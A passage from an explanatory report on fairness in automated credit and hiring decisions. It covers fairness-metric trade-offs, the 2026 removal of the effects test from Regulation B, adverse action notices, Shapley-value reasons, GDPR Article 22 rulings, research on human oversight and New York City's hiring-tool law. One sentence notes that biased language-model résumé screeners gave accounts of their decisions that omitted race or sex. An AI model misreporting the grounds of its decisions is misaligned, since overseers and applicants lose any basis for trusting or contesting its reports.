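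An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing applicants with similar incomes and credit records. In the first example, this might show that the new applicants fared no worse than similar people in group A. But the choice of what to hold constant can also hide the problem. If employers underpay members of group B, comparing only people with equal incomes removes the effect of that underpayment from the measured gap. The impact ratio works better as a reason to investigate than as a verdict, which is roughly its role in the three-step test. New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring tools but doesn't set a minimum ratio.

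### Why fairness measures conflict

Approval rates take no account of whether applicants would have repaid. Several other measures do, and a lender usually can't satisfy all of them at once. To see why, treat a prediction of default as a "positive" result that leads the lender to refuse the loan. Four quantities then describe how the model performs for any one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that would default.
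- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of future defaulters whom the lender approves by mistake.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would have repaid but whom the lender refuses.

In a group of N people, N × p would default, and the lender correctly refuses N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. Those correct refusals make up a share PPV of all refusals. For each correct refusal there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly refused, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who would have repaid gives

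FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, so are the last two terms, and the false positive rates can be equal only if p is the same for both groups. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.25 for both groups, and 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would default.

| Out of 2,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 800 |
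| Correctly refused | 300 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused | 75 | 150 |
| Would repay | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| False positive rate | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| Approval rate | 81.25% | 62.5% |

In both groups, the same share of refused applicants would have defaulted, and the lender approves the same share of would-be defaulters. Yet among applicants who would have repaid, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused as those in group A. The impact ratio is 0.77, so the lender also fails the four-fifths rule.

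If the lender lowered group B's false positive rate to 4.7 per cent and kept PPV at 0.8, it could catch only 28 per cent of the group's future defaulters, down from 75 per cent. To still catch 75 per cent at that false positive rate, it would need a model that predicts better than its current one, because 91 per cent of its refusals in group B would have to be correct.

A PPV of 0.8 is also high for lending. In the earlier scorecard example, twelve in thirteen applicants at the cut-off would have repaid, which means many refusals were mistakes. With base rates of 5 and 10 per cent, a PPV of 0.2 and the same FNR, the false positive rates are 16 and 33 per cent. The conflict therefore remains at low default rates when most of the people a lender refuses would have repaid.

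Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). She proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect model can't have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who would default have the same average score in both groups, and people who would repay do too. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. They can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

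The theorems explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker answered that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right because they used different measures and the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

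These theorems rule out only a law that requires every measure at once, or one that requires "fairness" and lets each side pick the measure that suits it. They don't prove that no automated system can be fair, as people sometimes assume. A regulator can still choose one measure and require it. If the main worry is that creditworthy people are losing loans, the regulator could require equal false positive rates. If it is that people are paying the wrong price for their risk, calibration is more relevant.

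A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate a false positive rate from its own records. Approval rates don't require this information, which is a large part of their appeal. But even a lender that predicted every default perfectly would approve 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B in the example above, for a ratio of 0.75. To meet a flat requirement of 0.8, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would default. The three-step test avoids this result because it uses the crude measure only to start the inquiry, and the lender may then justify the gap.

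### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

The third step matters more for machine learning than it did for Duke Power's intelligence test, because developers can produce thousands of models from the same records. Many will be about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. Near the cut-off, many applicants have almost the same estimated risk, so small choices in building the model decide which of them get loans. Variables also overlap, so a model can learn much the same thing from a bank balance as from an income.

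If 500 people from each group apply and a model approves 400 from group A and 300 from group B, the impact ratio is 0.75. A second model refuses 25 of those group A applicants and instead approves 25 more from group B who are just as likely to repay. Total approvals and the lender's expected profit stay the same, but the ratio rises to 0.87. A lender that knew of the second model and kept the first would have trouble explaining why it needed the larger gap.

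Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examined how far such a search can go in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). Once it is known who repaid, someone can nearly always construct a model that would have done better on those particular people, but it may not do better on the next applicants. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model, for example, showed a different bias in the live trial. The search is also limited by the size of each group and its default rate, which determine the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity. This is why the perfect lender above could not close its gap without making mistakes.

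They also proved that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case. This is a weak excuse for a lender that didn't look for such a model, because the proof concerns the worst case, and they found that methods that need little computation often identify better models in practice.

Their remaining objection is that a definition based only on the gap between groups and the lender's needs can favour an algorithm that gives both groups fewer loans. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, and an alternative that serves the lender equally well would approve 60 and 55 per cent. The definition would favour the alternative because the gap falls from 20 points to 5. In a later version of the paper, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer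 and his co-authors concluded that no purely numerical definition is adequate and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, offers a more practical approach. The method fixes the performance a lender needs and searches for the model with the smallest disparity. It either finds a model with less disparity or certifies that none exists. The certificate would be useful to a lender because a failed search doesn't normally prove that no alternative exists. But it covers only linear models, which include most scorecards, and only the data and performance limits the user supplied. A decision-tree model or new data might still do better, and a lender can rule out alternatives by setting very tight performance limits.

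The Justice Department's reading of Title VII would make such alternatives hard to use in court. Its Office of Legal Counsel maintains that an alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and that the employer should win if this is reasonably debatable. Whether two statistical models are equally effective is almost always debatable, because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can come from the choice of test records. The phrase "equally effective" doesn't appear in the statute, and the opinion relies partly on *Wards Cove* for it. The 1991 amendment requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision, but four justices had used nearly the same phrase a year before *Wards Cove*, so the point is open to argument.

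On this view, even a voluntary search carries some legal risk. Under the opinion, a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance, and picking the second model above because it approves more of group B might count as that. But the Supreme Court noted in the New Haven case that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before anyone has applied is in a better legal position than New Haven, which discarded exam results after seeing who passed.

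### What the 2026 rule removed from Regulation B

Until 2026, American lenders of every kind faced a version of the three-step test under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This version was known as the "effects test". Under the official commentary, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the lender had a sound business reason for it and no less harmful practice would reasonably have served as well. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. It was based on what congressional committees had written about the Act, which did not itself mention effects.

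The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The Bureau adopted its proposal as written after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

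Disparate treatment remains illegal, including through proxies, but the new commentary covers a proxy only if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A lender still breaks the rule if it refuses certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but not if its model learns by itself to use postcode as a stand-in for race and nobody intended this. The effects test had covered the second case by requiring the lender to justify the practice regardless of intent.

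The same rule narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover business conduct, such as where a lender placed its branches and advertisements, but now covers only spoken or written statements and images, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The change also matters for outcome tests, because a lender can improve its impact ratio by keeping weaker applicants away. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

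The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, which the Bureau reads as a reference to the lender's reasons. It lacks the phrases the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised disparate impact in housing and in age discrimination, which cover actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home or "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The Bureau added that the effects test could push lenders into balancing their decisions by race, in conflict with the Constitution. Lenders' groups welcomed the change. *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, from America's Credit Unions, argues that it will reduce uncertainty and stop the threat of liability from deterring new credit programmes.

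Critics answer that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of" to describe what Title VII forbids. This is true but doesn't settle much, because the words come from the Court's opinion, and Title VII also contains the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". The critics' argument from history is better. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) points out that regulators had read the Act this way for almost 50 years under both parties, and that Congress amended it several times without objecting. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court gave weight to similar silence from Congress. But by then every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted disparate impact in housing, and the appeals courts have never been as clear about credit. As Husch Blackwell notes, the Sixth Circuit assumed that such claims exist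 without deciding the point, and the D.C. Circuit expressly left it open.

Nobody knows how much the change will harm borrowers. In its analysis of the rule, summarised in GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the Bureau expected lenders' compliance costs to fall but had no data to estimate by how much. It accepted that some consumers may find it harder to get credit.

### The court challenges and the law that remains

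The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of the four sell statistical analysis or software that helps lenders find discrimination in their models (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026), so they also have a commercial interest in the test. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* (2026). The article predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer,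 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court could reject the Bureau's interpretation. For the same reason, judges did not have to defer to the old effects test either.

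Mortgage borrowers have firmer protection. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured on one, and the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in 2015 still allows disparate impact claims under it. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its own version of the three-step test and leave the details to the courts, according to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate* (2026). The proposal would not overturn the 2015 decision. Car loans, credit cards and personal loans have no equivalent federal protection.

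ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026) reports that two of the main federal bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, have also removed disparate impact from their examinations. A private plaintiff is a poor substitute for an examiner, who can ask for all of a lender's decisions, because a refused borrower sees only one.

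State law fills part of the gap. On the day the Bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. NCLC also lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strong statutes. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general confirmed in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has disparate impact rules that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois will extend disparate impact to employment more broadly from June 2027. A lender that uses one credit model nationwide may therefore still have to test it for unequal outcomes, while one that lends only in a state without such a law may have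 little reason to.

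## The duty to give reasons and the duty to have a human review

An outcome test needs data on hundreds of applicants, which a refused borrower doesn't have. The duty to give reasons and the duty of human review give that borrower something to act on. The review can come before a decision takes effect or after the applicant objects. American lending law relies mainly on the duty to give reasons, while European data protection law contains both duties.

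### The American adverse action notice

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send a written notice that either gives the specific reasons or offers to supply them if the applicant asks within 60 days. Two common answers are that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score and that the lender was following its internal policies. Either would fit almost everyone the lender turned down, and the text of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, treats both as insufficient.

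The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a main reason even if its link with repayment is obscure; the commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. An applicant who has lived at the same address for three years can't tell from that whether the lender wanted four years or 20.

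The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If a lender's policy is to refuse everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the score falls in a grey band and a member of staff then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both the score and the staff member's assessment.

A fact can be true of an applicant without being the reason for the refusal. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with good credit and a steady income, because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether to give "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason. The column's answer was neither, because the income was sufficient and the bank's concern was how long it would last.

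A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice when a decision about credit, insurance or employment relies on information from a credit bureau or similar company. The notice is meant to alert people to negative information, and they have 60 days to ask for more details, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its own reasons, because a person with a good bureau score may fail the lender's test. An employer that ranks résumés with software and uses no outside report generally doesn't have to give rejected applicants reasons under either law.

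### How a scorecard produces its reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard can find the main reasons for a refusal by identifying the facts on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The commentary allows the lender to use the average for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

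The two references can produce different answers. Suppose a scorecard uses only income, worth up to 35 points, and payment history, worth up to 60. The cut-off is 60 points.

| | Income | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 48 | 70 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 32 | 62 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost 12 points on income and 28 on payment history, so the main reason is payment history. Compared with those who just passed, the person lost 20 points on income and 12 on payment history, so the main reason is income. The answer changes because many of those who just passed had flawed payment records but good incomes. Both answers describe the same scorecard accurately, and the commentary permits both.

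A lender would probably list both variables if there were only two, but when there are 12 and the notice gives four reasons, the choice of reference can determine whether a particular reason appears.

Neither method tells the applicant what would have to change. The highest possible income would add only 25 points, for a total of 55, so someone who received the notice about income could double their salary and be refused again. A spotless payment record would add 40 points, for a total of 70. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to state what would have reversed the decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

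### Shapley values and complex models

In a model built from hundreds of decision trees, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so a lender has no table of points to read to find the reasons for a decision. Lenders can use an attribution method, which divides the model's prediction among its inputs. The best-known methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

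The analyst starts with a reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the prediction. The order of the swaps can affect the result, so the method averages over every possible order. For an applicant with n facts, the value of fact i is

sum over every set S of the other facts of: [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here s is the number of facts in S, and f(S) is the prediction when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the reference. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the facts in S, and no others, come before i.

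For example, a model gives the reference applicant a 4 per cent risk of default. The real applicant has a high card balance and has recently moved house. The balance alone would raise the risk to 6 per cent and the move alone to 5, but together they raise it to 13.

Balance: ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (13 − 5) = 5 percentage points
Move: ½ × (5 − 4) + ½ × (13 − 6) = 4 percentage points

The two values add up to 9 percentage points, the gap between 4 and 13 per cent. The lender described earlier, which breaks even at a risk of 7.7 per cent, would refuse the loan and list the balance first on the notice. Yet changing either fact alone would have got the applicant the loan, since the risk would have been 5 per cent without the balance and 6 per cent without the move. The Shapley values do not show this because the method splits the joint effect equally between the two facts.

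Shapley values also depend on the reference group. In an ordinary scorecard, where facts don't interact, a fact's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that fact minus the reference group's average points for it. The applicant in the table would therefore get the same two conflicting answers from Shapley values.

Larger models require further choices. Thirty variables can form more than a billion combinations, so the software usually has to estimate each variable's contribution or use a shortcut suited to the type of model. Overlapping variables also split their combined effect. If three measures of debt each lower an applicant's score by 6 points and a short time in the job lowers it by 8, the short time in the job is listed first, although debt lowered the score by 18 in total. The lender can group the debt measures, but the grouping also affects which reasons the applicant sees.

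A language model's written account of its own decision is much weaker evidence than any of this, because it is more generated text, not something calculated from the decision. For example, the accounts from the biased résumé screeners that Karvonen and Marks tested contained no mention of race or sex. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a guide for examining banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. One criterion in its illustrative scoring method is whether an output can be traced to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

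### The withdrawn circulars

The Bureau had explained in two circulars how it believed existing law applied to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022).

The CFPB (2024) released the second circular in September 2023 and officially published it the following April. The Bureau's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the circular warned lenders not to tick the closest one when the real reason was different. If a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason to give. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have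 to name the type of shop.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew that day, according to NCLC (2025). The duty to give reasons still applies, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and the circulars created no obligations of their own. The core changes that Greenberg Traurig list in the 2026 rewrite of Regulation B do not alter that duty. A lender that can't work out which factors led to a refusal still can't write a lawful notice, so the main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows from the regulation.

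The withdrawal matters more in doubtful cases, such as the refusal based on the applicant's profession, where lenders no longer have the Bureau's guidance on how specific a reason must be. NCLC advises that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in consumer lawsuits.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that restores the earlier position. Its number and content closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may be describing that document by mistake. Lenders would be unwise to rely on the column without seeing the circular.

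### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Yazgan, 2026) treats these rights as part of a wider legal emphasis on human oversight. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

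The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole. A credit bureau could say that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that an employee had looked at the file. SCHUFA made the first argument after a bank refused someone a loan based on a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA provided the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret.

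On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If only the bank's final step counted, the applicant would lack protection, because the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate and the bureau would have no duty to explain it.

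"Draws strongly" is a standard, and the Court gave no percentage. A bank that refuses everyone below 559 points clearly meets it, and a bank whose front-desk staff have no authority to change a red result most likely does too. The yellow files that German risk analysts read and decide are harder to classify, because it depends on how often the analysts depart from the score.

### What a company must explain

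The Court considered what an explanation must contain in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of 27 February 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

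The Court required a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step in the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that showing how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result might be. The American notice lacks this information, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In the earlier example, the applicant would learn that a spotless payment record would have brought the score to 70.

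If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The American notice is less informative, but a refused borrower receives it without any such dispute and without having to know about a right of access.

SmarterArticles doubts that the ruling will help people much, and cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". This criticism applies well to a list of Shapley values, which would mean little to most borrowers. A counterfactual is more useful because a borrower can act on it, though it may not show whether the decision was a good one.

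In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would end the old argument that automation is rarely "necessary" for a contract when an employee could do the job. The proposal kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, so people would depend even more on human review for protection.

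### Ben Green's case against human oversight

People disagree about whether human review can do this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others, such as a Washington State law on facial recognition, require "meaningful" human review. Green argues against these policies as follows.

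1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms for important decisions on condition that a person oversees each one.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will then correct it.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place, while making its use look safe and acceptable.
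5. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the decision, although that official had little control over the system.

Green proposes two conditions on governments' use of algorithms, rather than leaving the algorithms to run alone. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight works in practice. It must then obtain public approval before using the algorithm. The demand for evidence seems stronger than the demand for public approval, given that an elected government chose Robodebt.

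The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is about what people can do under the conditions researchers have studied. The fourth premise also depends on what would happen without the policy. If an agency would otherwise have dropped the algorithm, the human reviewer has helped bring a bad system into use. If the agency would have run it without a reviewer, even a poor reviewer may prevent some harm.

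Green also limits his argument to human judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its result. An appeal is different because the person affected can bring facts that neither the algorithm nor the first official had.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the third premise in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates to interview for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The candidates being compared were equally qualified, and their names and memberships indicated whether they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants sometimes chose alone and sometimes saw simulated AI recommendations with no racial preference, a moderate one or a severe one.

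Participants chose the groups at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. An implicit association test is a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. Taking one beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job's status.

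These were online volunteers with no job at stake, and professional recruiters might behave differently. The equal qualifications also made it easy to follow the system, since either candidate was a defensible choice. But real reviewers often see bias in this form, as decisions that each look defensible. Suppose a system rejects 20 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another. Someone who reads ten files from each group would expect to see two rejections in one and three in the other, a difference that looks like chance. The pattern shows up only across hundreds of decisions, so a careful person reviewing one file at a time could miss it.

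The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

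Both experiments support Green's third premise, at least for bias. They also suggest that an organisation gains more by correcting the recommendations than by adding a person to check them. But the professionals' prejudices persisted even when the recommendations were fair, so a fair system with a human reviewer can still produce unfair decisions.

### When a reviewer improves the result

A reviewer can also make an accurate system worse by overturning good decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who spots half of the mistakes corrects 50. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 900 good decisions, that adds 45 new mistakes, and the net gain is only 5. At 10 per cent it adds 90, and the applicants would have been better off without the review. Review helps only if

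error rate × share of mistakes corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of good decisions overturned

Reducing errors through human review becomes harder as systems improve. If only 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who corrects half of them will still add more errors than they remove if they overturn more than about 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions.

Review is easier when the reviewer reads only doubtful cases. If 200 of the first system's decisions are close to the cut-off and 60 of those are wrong, the reviewer who overturns 10 per cent of good decisions would correct 30 mistakes and add 14 new ones, for a net gain of 16 correct decisions. This supports the banks' use of yellow files, provided that the system can identify the doubtful cases.

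The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of Green's diagnosis but thinks better design can make oversight work. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A rule that a person must look at each decision is easy to check, but the EDPS definition is closer to a standard. To know whether it complies, an organisation has to measure whether its reviewers improve outcomes.

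Several conditions follow from the mistaken assumptions that the EDPS describes.

- The system must recognise unusual cases and pass them to a person. A benefits system, for example, should do so when a claimant's declared income conflicts with official records.
- The reviewer needs time, training, an indication of how confident the system is, and a clear rationale for its result.
- The reviewer must have the authority to override the system and must not fear punishment for using it.
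- Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

The last condition is the most demanding, because a person's signature would no longer be enough to make an automated decision count as a human one. The other conditions address familiar failures. In 2020, for example, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

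Expertise alone does not ensure that a human reviewer will catch a system's errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell sharply among radiologists at every level of experience. A confidence figure may help reviewers, but it comes from the same system. If a credit model consistently overestimates women's risk, its confidence figures for those estimates may be just as high as for the others.

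### Wrong facts, appeals and records

Reasons and review are most useful when the problem is a wrong fact. In the earlier scorecard example, two late payments lowered the applicant's score to 543, below the cut-off of 559. If one of those payments belonged to somebody else, correcting the file would raise the score to 558, and the lender would still refuse. If both did, the lender would approve the loan. When a notice gives "payment history" as the reason, the applicant knows where to look and can see in the bureau's file which payments it recorded. Shapley values can't reveal the mistake, because they are calculated from the recorded facts, whether or not those facts are correct.

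A reviewer can also do a good job of checking a disputed payment, which means comparing a bank statement with a file. Few people could tell whether a default risk of 12.6 per cent should have been 9 per cent. A reviewer with enough authority can consider facts the model has no field for, such as a parent's planned return to work after leave.

These protections help only applicants who receive the notice, understand it and object, and those with the least time or confidence may not do so. An appeal also corrects only one decision, so the same mistake can remain in thousands of others unless someone looks for it. Colorado's new law adds a right to ask for human review of some automated decisions, and that right will have the same limitations.

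Records make it possible to look for such patterns. A lender that records its reasons for refusals can check whether one factor accounts for an unusual share of them, and a court can compare the reason on a notice with the data the lender had then. The OCC's guide warns that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't provide real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective.

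If reviewers confirm 9,990 of 10,000 automated refusals, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. A bank can find out which by mixing in test files with deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

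## Which systems and which companies a rule covers

An oversight rule covers only the systems that meet its definition. American law, for example, gives a rejected borrower a right to reasons but generally gives a rejected job applicant no such right, even if the lender and the employer used the same kind of model. A definition can depend on the technology, how much its output affects the decision, the size of the company or where the job is. Outsiders can easily check some of these facts, but only the company knows the others, and it can often change them with little effort.

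### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Under the law, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

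According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the law covers a tool only if it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law exempts spreadsheets, calculators and junk mail filters, as well as decisions about pay and dismissal. It also exempts tools that search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because it protects only those who have already applied for a particular job. The job, or the employment agency filling it, must have a link with the city.

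The words "substantially assist or replace" could cover almost any score that a recruiter looks at. The city narrowed them in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). They now apply in three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
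- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit if its output fell outside these situations. The same rule widened the technical part of the definition by dropping a condition about how developers had refined the tool, according to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. The law therefore covers a wide range of statistical software, but only where the employer gives it the leading role.

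Suppose an employer combines three marks out of 100: the tool's score, a recruiter's rating of the applicant's experience and the recruiter's rating of the cover letter. The tool needs an audit if the weights are 34, 33 and 33 per cent, because it then counts for more than any other criterion, but not if they are 32, 34 and 34. If the recruiter gives two applicants 70 on both counts and the tool scores them 90 and 40, their totals differ by 17 points under the first set of weights and 16 under the second, entirely because of the tool. The tool's influence depends on how widely the marks vary as well as on the weights, so if the recruiter rates nearly everyone at about 70, the tool's scores largely determine the ranking.

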